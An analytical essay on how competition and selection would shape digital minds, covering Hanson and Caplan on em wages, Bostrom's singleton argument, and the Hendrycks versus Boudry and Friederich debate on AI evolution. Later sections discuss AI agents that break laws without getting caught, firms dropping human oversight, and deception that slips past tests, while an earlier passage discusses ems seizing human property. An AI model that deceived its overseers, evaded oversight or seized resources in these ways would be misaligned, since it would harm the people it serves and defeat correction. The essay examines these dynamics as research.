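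Hanson argues against delay because hardware would keep improving during a ban. If its price halved every two years, after a 20-year ban the first legal uploads could make about a thousand times as many copies for the same money. The change would be more sudden, and a few early uploads would take a larger share of the jobs. This argument assumes that the ban eventually fails and that nobody uses the 20 years to prepare. A government that spent them building an inspection system or negotiating a treaty might be better prepared at the end, even though hardware would be cheaper.

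### Caplan's objections

The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, reviewed *The Age of Em* on Econlib in June 2016. He called its forecast that the economy would double every month Hanson's "single craziest claim". He argued that growth that fast would meet hundreds of bottlenecks, including natural resources, location and any crucial task that ems did badly, and that something as simple as zoning could hold it back. He added that even the most favourable political environments have plenty of regulation, especially of technologies that threaten people in power. In another Econlib (2016) post he ruled out annual doubling too.

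In *Caplan on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that people could have said the same before farming or industry, and that obstacles delayed both but didn't stop them. A city or nation that removed the obstacles might also quickly dominate the world, which would be a strong reason to remove them. Caplan replied at Econlib that monthly doubling means overcoming an accelerating series of bottlenecks, since bigger and faster changes meet more of them. He thought one in a million was a generous estimate of the chance, even if ems existed.

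One in a million seems too low. Hanson notes in *Caplan Debate Status*, his summary of the exchange on Overcoming Bias, that growth rates have already jumped twice by a factor of more than fifty. But two jumps are weak evidence that a third would follow or be as large. Caplan accepts in a later Econlib post that an em economy would probably replace inefficient arrangements more readily than ours does, and he expects it to grow a few percentage points a year faster. If he is right, governments would have generations to respond. Wages would still fall, but more slowly, because the argument for falling wages depends on willing minds, lenders and hardware, none of which requires the economy to double every month.

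The point about zoning is a stronger objection to the argument about jurisdictions. Countries and cities already compete for firms and workers, yet costly regulation survives everywhere, so such competition removes these rules slowly, if at all. Hanson has to assume that a place would gain far more from allowing ems than places now gain from relaxing zoning, and how much more depends on the growth rate that Caplan disputes.

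Caplan's other main complaint was about which people would be copied. He thought employers would choose the most "robot-like" people, treat them as slaves and drive them with threats, which would make at least 90 per cent of Hanson's details wrong. Hanson challenged him to check, and Caplan judged five random pages to be 80 per cent wrong. Using the particulars Caplan gave, Hanson counted 63 per cent, and he attributed half of those errors to Caplan's assumption that ems would be almost literally robots. Hanson also argued that the threat of pain helps only with routine physical work, but Caplan pointed to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who produced a bomb quickly while working in fear of execution.

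This dispute matters little for wages. In *My Questions For Bryan*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says that fast population growth would push wages down however robot-like the ems were. Slavery would simplify the argument, because an owner doesn't have to ask whether a copy would find its life worth living. In the lawyer example, copying would continue until each copy earned $10,000 instead of $12,000.

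Caplan also argued that the speed of ems would make humans' property insecure. He calculated that if each generation of ems had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing it, the chance in one calendar year would be about 40 per cent, because about a hundred generations would pass each year. Hanson replied that he had offered humans "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee, and that he could say little about what would follow the em era. Caplan's calculation also applies to a limit on copying, which would have to survive about a hundred generations of ems a year if fast minds can overturn it.

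### Families that limit their own numbers

A clan might also choose to restrict copying. In the lawyer example, a clan that supplied the whole trade would collect $100 billion a year no matter how many copies it ran, so it would do better to run fewer and pay each of them more. Hanson suggested in 1994 that some families would centralize decisions about copying to control prices, much as software firms charge more than the cost of a copy to recover their development costs. He also noted that his wage argument holds only if there are too many willing uploads for them to conspire effectively to keep wages high.

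Two clans of equal ability might be enough for competition, since each could gain by adding copies while the wage was above its threshold. But the second clan has to pay for training first, and it may stay out if it expects the first to slash prices in response. The extra payoff in Hanson's wage formula allows for this. A thousand clans spread over many trades might also leave only a handful in each, and these clans, each acting as a unit, could collude far more easily than a million strangers.

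If collusion raised wages high enough in one trade, clans from other trades could still borrow to retrain and enter it. Hanson also expects other organizations to distrust clans whose members cooperate too strongly. He argues on Overcoming Bias that modern institutions gave up the advantages of strong family clans to gain flexibility and specialization, and that em societies would probably do the same. A government that wanted high wages for ems would then face a dilemma, because breaking up the clans' cartels would push wages down.

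### AI systems that firms own

Hanson expected uploads to arrive first. He told io9 that, at the pace experienced researchers had described to him, machines would need two to four centuries to match people in most areas of AI. That forecast looks poor now that AI systems do a good deal of skilled work and nobody has emulated a human brain. But the wage argument depends less on uploads than his book does. In a footnote to the 1994 essay, he suggested that the hardware of the time might have been good enough for a slow AI contract lawyer.

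A firm that owns an AI system will run another copy whenever the copy brings in more than it costs. The firm doesn't need the copy's consent, so neither the terms a mind would accept nor its values limit how many copies are made. Selection among free uploads favours minds that value life even when it is hard, while selection among AI systems favours whatever owners and customers will pay for.

The price of the work falls towards the cost of hardware only if rival firms offer systems that are about as good. A firm that keeps its model's weights secret is like a clan that controls its own numbers. Nobody else can make copies, so the firm can charge enough to recover the cost of training. A competing model pushes the price down, as a second clan would. Publishing the weights has the same effect, because anyone with the hardware can then run the model.

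The blogger Scott Alexander thinks the same logic leads well beyond ems. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of *The Age of Em*, he imagines a battery company that replaces its workers with robots, then its inventor and chief executive with algorithms. Eventually its shareholders are banks run by algorithms and its customers are other companies, so the economy grows without serving anybody. He sees the em economy as an early stage of this process. Ems could also come to resemble owned AI systems. He argues that employers who could adjust an em's attention and control its reward centre could make it want nothing except its work. Employers would then set the acceptance threshold themselves.

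Some restrictions would be easier to enforce if firms owned the copies, because governments can license, tax and sue a firm that runs a million copies in a known data centre. John Smith's copies are hidden and have every reason to protect him. But a country that limits how many copies its firms may run will still lose work to countries that don't, and anyone who steals the weights can run hidden copies as John did.

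## Why does Bostrom hold that only a singleton could control evolution?

Hanson expects a country that limits copying to lose work to countries that don't. Bostrom generalizes this mechanism into an argument about what kind of power could escape it. With its assumptions written out, the argument runs as follows:

1. If nobody intervenes, competition will favour fitness-maximizing agents over eudaemonic ones.
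2. In that case, eudaemonic agents will die out or shrink to a negligible share, unless somebody either keeps fitness-maximizing agents from arising or changes the fitness function so that eudaemonic traits pay, at least in some niche.
3. Nobody can reliably keep fitness-maximizing agents from arising.
4. A free market will not change the fitness function enough by itself, so the change will take a deliberate policy.
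5. Such a policy makes the power that adopts it less productive than it could be.
6. Among competing powers, those that give up productivity eventually lose out to those that don't, or else they drop the policy.
7. A singleton has no outside competitors, so it can go on bearing the cost.

Therefore, only a singleton could prevent the loss of eudaemonic agents in the long run.

The argument depends on its first premise, which Bostrom neither asserts nor denies. The conclusion is also only about what a singleton could do, and a singleton might not care about eudaemonic agents or might govern badly. Assadi likewise thinks a world government would make an evolutionary future avoidable without guaranteeing that anyone avoids it.

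Bostrom rejects the argument that, even if the first premise is true, there is no reason to act because fitter agents deserve the world's resources. He replies that if a plague killed every mammal, the pathogen would have proved fitter, but nobody would think this was good. He also rejects the fatalist view that evolutionary theory makes the outcome inevitable. The theory describes which types spread under given conditions, and agents who understand those conditions may be able to change them.

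### Preventing new types from arising

Random copying errors are relatively easy to prevent. Engineers could check each upload against its original, and could encrypt the control systems of self-reproducing machines so that almost any random change would destroy the machine instead of producing a variant. Biological parents could screen embryos for unwanted mutations, or use cloning to avoid reshuffling genes.

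But error checking would not stop minds from changing through learning, enhancement or the exchange of modules. A mind that was harmless when copied may later adopt an ideology that makes it want to multiply, and engineers who understand each of two modules well may not foresee how they will behave when joined. Preventing all such changes might require the "fossilized" society that Bostrom rejects.

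Prevention also fails if the founding population already includes people who would gladly give up leisure to multiply. Suppose, as before, that one group doubles every twelve months and another every ten. Even if only one founder in a million belongs to the faster group, that group will make up half the population after about a hundred years. Keeping out 999 of every 1,000 such founders would delay this by only fifty years. Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to remove them all, so he calls prevention a "non-starter". He would keep it as a supplement for clear and specific dangers, such as by outlawing the building of powerful AI systems whose goals are hostile to human values.

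The point about founders is weaker if the first digital minds are AI systems, because developers choose what they build, whereas nobody chose the range of human characters. However, each developer chooses only its own systems. Prevention would have to bind every developer in every country, including those that expected to profit from a harder-working mind. Even if prevention could work, it would need something close to a singleton, so Bostrom's conclusion doesn't depend much on his dismissal of prevention.

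### Why a free market would not be enough

The alternative is to let new types appear but change which of them multiply. A society that did this could allow experiments and intervene later if one turned out badly. Bostrom mainly suggests taxing outsourcing and subsidizing eudaemonic minds.

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that individuals would strike the right balance between eudaemonic living and ceaseless work without a policy. An economist might object that people who value music and friendship can spend their own money on them. On this view, eudaemonic living resembles consumption, while outsourcing and ceaseless work resemble investment, and governments see no special need to tax investment so that people will consume more.

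Property rights may not protect eudaemonic agents. Very powerful fitness-maximizing agents could rob them in a coup or through a long series of small assaults, or influence governments to pass unfair laws. Either side could steal from the other, but Bostrom expects the more productive side to gain on balance. Even if property rights were perfectly enforced, whoever grew fastest would get the unclaimed resources of space.

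Values may also drift. To avoid this, eudaemonic agents would have to live forever without changing their preferences, or pass those preferences on undiluted to nearly all their descendants. Suppose one eudaemonic mind in a thousand turns into a fitness-maximizer in each generation, and none turns back. Even if both types multiply equally fast, the eudaemonic share would fall to 37 per cent of its original level after 1,000 generations and to less than 1 per cent after 5,000. To keep the share stable, at least as many fitness-maximizers would have to become eudaemonic.

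Bostrom suggests "safety pacts" as a possible remedy, in which a mind appoints trusted agents to reverse any change to itself that it would not have approved beforehand. An upload might appoint a copy of itself. The pact probably has to keep the same judge throughout, because if each version judged only the next, a long series of acceptable changes could produce a mind that the first version would have rejected.

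Finally, the survival of eudaemonic minds is a public good, meaning that everyone who wants it benefits whether or not they helped pay for it. Suppose a million people would each give up to $100 to ensure such minds exist in the distant future, and a fund of $10 million would be enough. If everyone paid $10, everyone would be better off. But one person's $10 makes almost no difference to whether the fund succeeds, so each has a reason to keep the money and hope the others pay.

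People give to wildlife charities, so the fund would probably receive some money. But markets tend to supply too little of a public good, and under steady selection an underfunded effort may not be enough to preserve the eudaemonic agents. A fund that made up for half of their competitive disadvantage would halve the speed of their decline without stopping it.

A national government could deal with much of this by enforcing property rights and taxing everyone to pay for the fund. The three market failures therefore show only that some government is needed, and Bostrom needs a further argument to show that a government with rivals would fail.

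### Selection among powers

Suppose there are ten states of equal size, and nine of them grow at 5 per cent a year. The tenth prevents any other type from gaining ground on its eudaemonic citizens within its borders, but this limits its growth to 4 per cent. After 230 years, its share of the total has fallen from 10 per cent to just over 1 per cent, even though its domestic policy has worked perfectly. This is higher-level selection, which acts on whole states as ordinary selection acts on individuals.

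In this example, the tenth state has also grown more than 8,000-fold, so its rivals have outcompeted it only in the milder sense that its share has shrunk. To die out, it would have to lose what it already holds, perhaps by conquest. Bostrom thinks a protective power would become marginalized or extinct, or would have to drop its policy. He thinks this could happen quickly where minds copy themselves fast.

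Assadi offers the rise of farming as a plausible historical case. Farming produced more food per unit of land than foraging, so farming societies were larger and tended to win fights over territory. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers, but over thousands of years nearly all foragers moved away, died or took up farming. A band could keep its own customs for a time without affecting which customs spread.

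Modern history supports Bostrom less well. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably make these countries less competitive. Assadi thinks such practices survive partly because technology has been changing too fast for selection among institutions to take full effect. By the time one arrangement has begun to spread, conditions favour another. If technological change eventually slows, selection would have longer to work. The survival of inefficient laws is therefore weak evidence about the very long run, but it suggests that a state can keep such laws for generations.

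A large lead might also make up for the growth lost to protection. In *Re: The Future of Human Evolution*, a mailing-list reply to Bostrom's paper, Michael Wilson (2004) quotes another participant, Sebastian Hagen, who pointed out that two civilizations are unlikely to reach superintelligence at about the same time. The earlier one might have so much more infrastructure and research when they met that its inefficiency wouldn't matter. Under exponential growth, however, such a lead lasts for less time than one might expect. If protection slows growth by one percentage point a year, a power ten times larger than its rival stays ahead for about 230 years, and making it a hundred times larger adds only another 230. Hagen's point is more persuasive when the supply of territory limits growth, because a more efficient latecomer can't outgrow a rival that already holds most of the territory and can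 defend it.

Bostrom adds that a power might give up its values before anyone defeats it. If a government foresees that protecting certain minds will lead to its defeat, it may reduce that protection at once. Changes that selection would take a long time to produce could then happen almost immediately, before any protected mind has lost a contest.

Anticipatory surrender is rational only if it gains something. A state that will become marginal whatever it does has no reason to give up two centuries of good life first. It has a reason if the sacrifice would let it survive until it was safe and then return to its old values, a strategy Assadi also mentions. But this is risky because its values could drift. After a thousand generations of selecting its members for ceaseless work, a population might no longer want anything else.

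### The detour through war

Bostrom considers one way eudaemonic agents might survive without anyone planning a singleton. If property rights break down, a general war over resources may follow. Bostrom doubts that the less efficient agents would die out in such a war, even though ecologists would expect that outcome for two kinds of organism competing for one niche. His reason is that the agents can form alliances, and the sides need not divide neatly into eudaemonic and fitness-maximizing agents.

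Human alliances shift, but advanced minds might be able to make permanent commitments and prove it, perhaps by letting others scan their minds and control their motivation. At the start of the war, growing coalitions would bargain for the support of unaffiliated agents. Suppose one coalition has a strength of 48 and another has 47. A group of eudaemonic agents has 4.5, because it is a tenth less efficient than a similar group of workers, which would have 5. Whichever coalition the eudaemonic group joins will be the stronger one, so the group can demand a guarantee of its way of life in return for joining, even though it is less efficient.

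If their coalition wins and the guarantee is permanent, these agents are safe, but agents who joined the losing side may not be. Bostrom calls such a conflict a costly and risky detour, since the parties would have paid for weapons, lost lives and missed chances to trade. He also has to assume that nobody uses a weapon that kills everyone.

The guarantee has to bind the coalition's stronger members. Bostrom stresses that eudaemonic agents could not change their allegiance after victory, but their loyalty wouldn't protect them from allies who no longer needed them. The guarantee would also have to bind every copy and descendant of those allies, so permanent commitment would require a solution to value drift. These are demanding requirements for mind-scanning technology that doesn't exist.

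Bostrom counts the victorious alliance as a singleton because it would be a global regime able to enforce basic laws on its members. To stay stable, it would need to have no outside competitors and to keep internal changes from overturning its founding agreement. He expects this to require some control of its members' evolution, through different taxes for the two kinds of agent and perhaps a ban on creating the most dangerous types. He concludes that it would be better to create a singleton directly, which would avoid some of the waste and risk of a war.

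### Does a singleton escape selection?

Bostrom's definition of a singleton includes having no serious outside competitors, so that point needs no proof. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of his later book, likewise defines a singleton as internally coordinated and without opponents. But anyone who uses the argument has to show that a real institution could meet the definition and continue to meet it. Assadi passes on a remark by the researcher Lukas Finnveden that the same challenges would arise each time civilizations from different planets met, so even a power that had united its own civilization might still have rivals.

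A power with no competitors escapes higher-level selection, because selection needs at least two units that differ and that grow or survive at different rates. A singleton that spends a tenth of its output on protecting leisure will be poorer than it could have been, but no rival can gain from this. It could still ruin itself or fail to prevent a natural disaster, but those would be ordinary failures of government rather than losses to a more productive rival.

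Competition within the singleton is a more serious difficulty. Wilson raised this problem in reply to Hagen. He argued that even if a single enforcer stopped minds from harming one another, meaningful competition between agents inside the civilization would continue unless someone isolated conscious minds from unconscious ones. A peaceful world could therefore still become an economy with no conscious minds in it.

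The best reply to Wilson is that Bostrom's singleton must do much more than police its members. It has to change the incentives within its borders. It has a reason to do so, because competition might otherwise produce citizens who no longer supported its constitution, which would threaten its survival. This answers Wilson if the policy works. But provinces, firms and agencies within the singleton will also grow at different rates, and many could gain by evading its taxes. Having no rivals lets the singleton sustain the policy, but it still has to enforce it against its own members.

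### Is the thesis true by definition?

Bostrom says that all singletons share one essential property, the ability to solve global coordination problems, and he lists avoiding undesirable evolutionary pathways among those problems. The claim that only a singleton could control evolution then looks close to a tautology, since only something that can solve global coordination problems could solve this one. He also counts stable alliances, self-enforcing moral codes and even a general convergence of values as singletons, so a critic could fairly complain that he would call any successful arrangement a singleton.

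The best reply is that the definition doesn't settle whether protecting eudaemonic agents is a global problem. Bostrom needs the argument about higher-level selection to show that it is, and that argument could be wrong. If defence were much easier than attack, a small state could ignore its more productive neighbours. Assadi thinks some foragers on remote islands were once in this position, because farmers had no ships that could reach them. In such a world, eudaemonic agents might survive among many independent powers that had agreed on nothing, and those powers could not reasonably be called a singleton. The thesis would also fail if protecting valued traits didn't reduce productivity.

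The definition also excludes more than the critic allows. Shared norms are not enough, because Bostrom requires a moral code to be prescriptive enough to make world society as a whole act in a coordinated, goal-directed way. A singleton must also control matters such as taxation, so a treaty that dealt only with the copying of minds, and left its members free to tax, trade and fight as they liked, would not obviously qualify. If such a treaty protected eudaemonic agents permanently, it would be a counterexample to the claim that only a singleton could control evolution. Bostrom could reply that no treaty that narrow would last, because members would use their remaining freedom to gain an advantage and then break it. That may be true, but it is a prediction about how states behave and does not follow from the definition of a singleton.

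Bostrom's broad definition of a singleton makes his conclusion less useful as political advice. Assadi finds it unclear whether the United States under the Articles of Confederation, from 1781 to 1789, was one state or many, and says that a similar worldwide confederation would be equally hard to classify. Bostrom's argument, if sound, gives people who want to protect eudaemonic agents a reason to seek lasting coordination that covers everyone. It gives them no basis for choosing between a world government, a confederation and a shared moral code, though his warning about permanent global oppression applies more to some of these than to others.

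## Can rules, taxes and subsidies make valued traits pay?

A singleton of any form would still need policies that worked on its inhabitants. Bostrom's paper suggests several, and he later added others with Carl Shulman, a fellow researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The policies include bans, taxes with subsidies, limits on copying, compulsory endowments for new copies, limits on ownership and reserved niches. Each has a drawback, and most work only if officials can tell which minds have the traits they want to protect.

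### Bans and taxes

A government could outlaw some kinds of mind. Bostrom thinks a ban might be appropriate for agents with psychopathic tendencies. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) also proposes stopping firms and states from creating minds that could not have adequately good lives. But Bostrom considers it crude to ban outsourcing, because his scenario assumes that outsourcing is the most efficient way to do many tasks.

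The taxes and subsidies he prefers would do less damage than a ban. Suppose an upload could save 50 by hiring an outside planner, 10 by hiring a translator and 2 by hiring a bookkeeper. A ban on hiring them would cost it 62. With a tax of 5 on each service, it would do its own bookkeeping and still hire the other two. The economy would lose 2 instead of 62, and the government would collect 10 to spend on subsidies.

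This works less well if minds save the most money by giving up the functions that make them worth protecting. The upload in the example keeps its bookkeeping and gives up its planning, although planning probably has more to do with being a conscious self. A government might therefore need different tax rates for different functions, and a theory of which functions matter.

### What protection costs

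Separate tax codes for the two kinds of agent could keep their shares of wealth steady. Suppose each group starts with 100, and wealth grows by 10 per cent a period for fitness-maximizing agents and by 8 per cent for eudaemonic agents. Without intervention, the fitness-maximizers will be more than six times as rich as the eudaemonic agents after 100 periods. If the government instead takes 10 per cent of the fitness-maximizers' returns and gives the money to the eudaemonic agents, both groups will have 109 after the first period. The fitness-maximizers earn 10 and pay 1, while the eudaemonic agents earn 8 and receive 1. Both groups therefore grow at 9 per cent, and their shares stay equal for as long as the tax lasts.

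A small eudaemonic group is much cheaper to protect. If it holds 10 units of wealth and the fitness-maximizers hold 90, a 2 per cent tax is enough. The fitness-maximizers earn 9 and pay 0.18, while the eudaemonic agents earn 0.8 and receive 0.18, so both groups grow at 9.8 per cent. If eudaemonic agents hold a share *s* of all wealth, the tax rate must be *s*/5, and everyone grows at 10 − 2*s* per cent. Keeping their share at one hundredth lowers growth by 0.02 percentage points, while keeping it at nine-tenths lowers growth by 1.8.

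The tax offsets the eudaemonic agents' disadvantage but doesn't remove it, so the tax can never end. The example assumes that fitness-maximizers don't hide their income or call themselves eudaemonic to collect the subsidy.

An outsider who pays no tax still grows at 10 per cent. Its size relative to the economy that grows at 9 per cent increases by a factor of (1.10/1.09)^100, or about 2.5, in 100 periods, and by a factor of more than 9,000 in 1,000 periods. Relative to the economy that grows at 9.8 per cent, the factors are only 1.2 and about 6. Protecting a small group therefore gives a country much more time, but any lasting reduction in growth eventually leaves it behind, which is why Bostrom doubts that local policies can last. Bostrom and Shulman raise a similar concern about protecting the welfare of AI systems today. They don't want the most ethically concerned companies and countries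 to adopt rules so burdensome that they fall behind, and would prefer several parties to act together.

### Why support requires control of numbers

The tax in the example gives money to eudaemonic agents as a group, however many of them there are. Bostrom points out that guaranteeing each mind a minimum income, by contrast, would soon bankrupt the government if uploads could copy themselves without limit, even with extremely fast economic growth.

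Suppose a government has $1 trillion a year to spend and pays $10,000 a year to each of a million minds. It can afford to pay 100 million. If the number of minds doubles every month, it will pass 100 million in less than seven months. After a year there will be 4.1 billion minds, and their stipends will cost $41 trillion a year. Even if the budget doubled over the same year, it would cover the stipends for less than one extra month.

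The stipend would encourage copying. If running a mind cost $1,000 a year, each copy would bring its lineage a net $9,000 a year. Once the government ran out of money and began to divide its budget equally, copying would still pay until there were a billion minds with $1,000 each. The money meant for leisure would then barely cover running costs. Most of it would also go to the lineages that had copied themselves the most, so the subsidy would produce fitness-maximizers among the minds the government wanted to protect.

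*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) raises the same problem for a universal basic income that covers both humans and digital minds. An equal payment would fall below what a human needs to live. Dividing the money according to how much good it does wouldn't help humans either, because the amount that keeps a human alive for a day might run a digital mind for a year. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that a universal safety net would require limits on digital reproduction in the short run, while human reproduction would create the same problem only in the very long run.

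To test whether such limits would be fair, Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a biochemical reactor. They expect that human societies would restrict this, perhaps by limiting the number of permits or by making parents deposit enough money beforehand to meet the child's needs. They argue that if these rules would be acceptable for humans, similar rules may be acceptable for digital minds. They also suggest that anyone who makes duplicates might have to share a single vote with them. Otherwise the people willing and able to pay for the most copies could decide elections and, through them, tax rates.

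Permits would affect selection differently from deposits. If every mind received the same number of permits and nobody could sell them, a rich lineage could not use its wealth to grow faster than a poor one, so hard work would no longer bring more descendants. Lineages that didn't use all their permits would still shrink as a share of the population. If minds could sell their permits, those that earned the most could buy more, and selection for hard work would resume.

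A compulsory deposit would still let richer minds make more copies, but it would reduce the advantage of constant work. Suppose a mind costs $12,000 a year to run. At 5 per cent interest, a deposit of $240,000 covers that forever, so a mind that starts with one can save everything it earns. If it works constantly and earns $30,000 a year, it can fund a copy's deposit every eight years. If it rests for a fifth of the time, it earns $24,000 a year and can fund one every ten years. The constant worker can therefore save 25 per cent more. Without deposits, both minds would pay their running costs out of their wages. The constant worker could then save $18,000 a year, which is 50 per cent more than the $12,000 the other could save.

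A government could give each lineage a fixed sum to divide among its members, without limiting how many members it has. This would protect the budget and remove the reward for copying, but it wouldn't guarantee any copy enough to live on. To guarantee each mind an income, the government would have to limit the number of minds and have a way to find copies made in secret.

### Limits on ownership and reserved niches

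Bostrom suggests that a singleton could restrict what non-eudaemonic agents may own. Suppose unconscious robots run a factory that earns 10 per cent a year. If the robots own it, they can spend the profits on more robots and factories. If only eudaemonic agents may own factories, the profits go to them, so they benefit from the robots' efficiency. This rule would protect eudaemonic agents from competition with the robots, but selection would continue among the owners. If one owner reinvested all the profits and another spent half of them on music, the first owner's wealth would grow at 10 per cent a year and the second's at 5 per cent.

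Barring the workers from owning property would also be hard to justify if they were conscious. Some of Bostrom's non-eudaemonic agents feel nothing, but others are conscious and do nothing but work, and the ban would make those a servant class. Bostrom and Shulman warn against treating digital minds as a subordinate caste. They suggest that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. For practical reasons, they still allow some unequal treatment, such as limiting the political power of illegally mass-produced copies.

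A niche of hardware, territory or kinds of work reserved for eudaemonic agents might not have to be large. Shulman and Bostrom consider how to divide the future's resources between humans and digital minds that get far more well-being out of them. If digital minds received 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent, someone who only wanted to maximize total well-being would find this about 99.99 per cent as good as giving digital minds everything. Humans might find it more than 90 per cent as good as keeping everything themselves, because the digital minds would create so much wealth. A niche for eudaemonic agents could need just as small a share of resources, but in Shulman and Bostrom's example the digital minds that receive the rest also have good lives. If the other 99.99 per cent went to machines that felt nothing, Bostrom would still count that as a disaster.

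A niche also needs a rule about which minds may enter. Minds inside it will still multiply at different rates, so over time it will fill with whichever kind meets the rule using the fewest resources.

### Paying for what an inspector can detect

No inspector can observe enjoyment directly, so the law has to reward something that usually goes with it, and minds may find ways to produce that with fewer resources. Suppose the law requires every mind to rest for eight hours a day. A mind could comply by pausing its program, which would use almost no computing power and give it no enjoyment.

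Paying for convincing behaviour would have the same weakness. Suppose a mind gets a subsidy of 10 if it passes a test for enjoyment. The computing power for real enjoyment costs 8, while a program that only produces the right answers costs 1. A mind that enjoys itself then gains 2 and a mind that doesn't gains 9, so the second kind will multiply faster. This can happen without anyone intending fraud, because a lineage that happens to lose its capacity for enjoyment and still passes the test will have more money to spend on copies.

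A good test would make imitating consciousness or enjoyment at least as expensive as having it. This is hardest when minds need a subsidy to keep these traits, because whatever a mind saves by going without them also makes an imitation cheaper. A test that only conscious minds could pass would solve this problem, but nobody knows how to write one.

Bostrom and Shulman describe how a behavioural test might easily go wrong. A developer could give a simple learning agent a virtual body with damage sensors and penalize it whenever a sensor fires. The agent would learn to protect an injured limb, plan ahead to avoid injury and look for virtual painkillers, which would meet most of the criteria scientists use to identify pain in animals. It might still feel no pain, but Bostrom and Shulman don't assume this. Evolution produced animal minds by selecting for useful behaviour, so they wouldn't find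 it very surprising if training for similar behaviour produced similar minds. They also warn that inspectors could overlook an agent that works on spreadsheets because it has no face or body, even if it shares important features with a sentient animal.

Tests that examine how a system works inside may be harder to fool. In 2023 Patrick Butlin and colleagues listed features that leading theories associate with consciousness, such as a global workspace, and proposed checking AI systems for them. Checking a system against the list can make it seem more or less likely to be conscious, but there is no pass mark. The theories behind the list are also in dispute. In 2025, supporters of global workspace theory and of integrated information theory published experiments on human volunteers that they had designed together. The results contradicted important predictions of both theories. As of 2026,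 a tax office would have no generally accepted test for consciousness to use.

Developers might build some of these features for commercial reasons. *Digital Minds*, an overview of research questions, notes that some influential AI researchers have tried to make systems more capable by giving them a global workspace. It also says we can reasonably be highly uncertain whether the designs that produce consciousness will have any commercial value. If they do, consciousness may not need a subsidy. If only the workspace is useful, and a workspace isn't enough for consciousness, subsidies based on a test for a workspace will go to many systems that aren't conscious.

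The law could avoid part of this problem by rewarding early uploads whose files match a registered scan of a human brain, instead of testing for enjoyment. A match would be hard to fake, since an inspector would only have to compare two files. But an upload changes as soon as it learns anything, so the law would have to specify how much change to allow. The rule would also exclude every AI system built from scratch, including any that were conscious. And it would discourage uploads from improving themselves, so the niche would come to resemble the static society that Bostrom wanted to avoid.

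### Who selects today's AI systems?

The fitness function for today's AI systems depends mainly on developers, who decide which models to train and release; their customers, who decide which ones earn money; and regulators, who can forbid some of them. Hendrycks disagrees with the philosophers Boudry and Simon Friederich about whether this gives people real control.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* argues that competition takes most of the choice away from developers. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so it will do at least as well, and sometimes better. Companies will copy the second agent or lose business, and they will remove human oversight when it slows them down. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish, even if some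 developers build altruistic ones, because those will lose out. He adds that AIs could go through millions or billions of generations in a human lifetime.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich (2024) accept that AI systems meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, but point out that farm animals and pets do too. Yet many breeds of dog are gentle and obedient, because breeders selected for these traits and killed or refused to breed from dogs that attacked people. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if humans control its reproduction. By that standard, AI systems are domesticated, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. They add that domesticated does not mean safe, since people also breed fighting dogs and an army could select AI systems for killing.

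The two sides use "selfish" slightly differently. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on Hendrycks's argument, counts an AI as selfish if it expands AIs' influence at humans' expense, even if it has no concept of humans. An obedient program that puts thousands of people out of work is selfish by this definition. Boudry and Friederich are concerned with agents that want to survive and dominate, whatever their designers intended. Breeding could easily produce the first kind of selfishness without the second.

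Bostrom worried instead that digital minds could lose consciousness or enjoyment. Breeders select for what they want, and most companies want cheap, useful work. If a developer could make a model 5 per cent cheaper by removing something that happened to make it conscious, few customers would notice and the cheaper model would sell better. That model might be perfectly docile, so domestication could keep humans in charge and still eliminate consciousness or enjoyment, unless somebody paid breeders to preserve them.

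Boudry and Friederich doubt that competition must make a technology worse. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers avoid dangerous airlines and regulators set standards. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious failures in the airline's security, and costly legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer under competition, contrary to what some early critics expected.

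These examples show that buyers, courts and regulators can shape a competitive market, which supports Bostrom's case for taxes and subsidies. But plane crashes are easy to notice, and they endanger the people who buy the tickets. An AI system may harm people who never bought it, and nobody can easily see whether a digital mind has lost its capacity for enjoyment. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than aviation because it has many uses and its inner workings are opaque. They reply that breeders succeeded without understanding genetics, though they also mention crops that became poisonous during breeding.

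### From breeding to open competition

Müller and colleagues think the comparison with domestic animals is too reassuring. Breeders select cows for their milk and maize for its size, and neither trait makes them harder to control. Developers select AI systems for intelligence, which could reduce the advantage that lets humans control them. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that chess programs now play far better than any human and are no harder to control than they used to be. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, so this is weak evidence about agents that can write software, spend money and use the internet.

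They also disagree about what happens when developers publish a model's weights. Anyone can then copy and modify the model, and Müller and colleagues think the result looks more like ecology than breeding. One developer may select for honesty, but the platforms that use its model may select for holding people's attention or evading filters. Boudry answers that this is still breeding with many breeders, just as thousands of farmers and dog owners selected for different things without a central plan. He thinks this variety makes it less likely that all AI systems will become selfish in the same way.

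That answer is little help to a government that wants to protect particular traits. The government can tax or license a few large developers fairly easily, but it is much harder to regulate a million users who each choose which copies to keep. The users might all be breeders in Boudry's sense and still produce an overall result that none of them chose.

Even a single developer can select for the wrong thing. Boudry argues that deception reduces a model's fitness because AI companies retrain models that appear deceptive. This holds for deception that companies notice, but retraining will leave alone or even favour deception that their tests miss. A bad test can favour misleading behaviour in a model that has no motive to mislead, just as it can favour imitation enjoyment. Boudry and Friederich's objection that a model would need selfish motives before it tried to hide them therefore doesn't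 apply to this kind of selection.

Both sides agree that domestication would end if AI systems began to spread varying copies of themselves without human approval. In Tierra, an artificial world, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites and arms races evolved, though Tierra's creator kept it safely confined. The newer Darwin Gödel Machine picks an AI coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version and tests whether it works better. Müller and colleagues think such methods are moving gradually towards open competition. Boudry replies that humans still choose the tests that determine which agents leave descendants.

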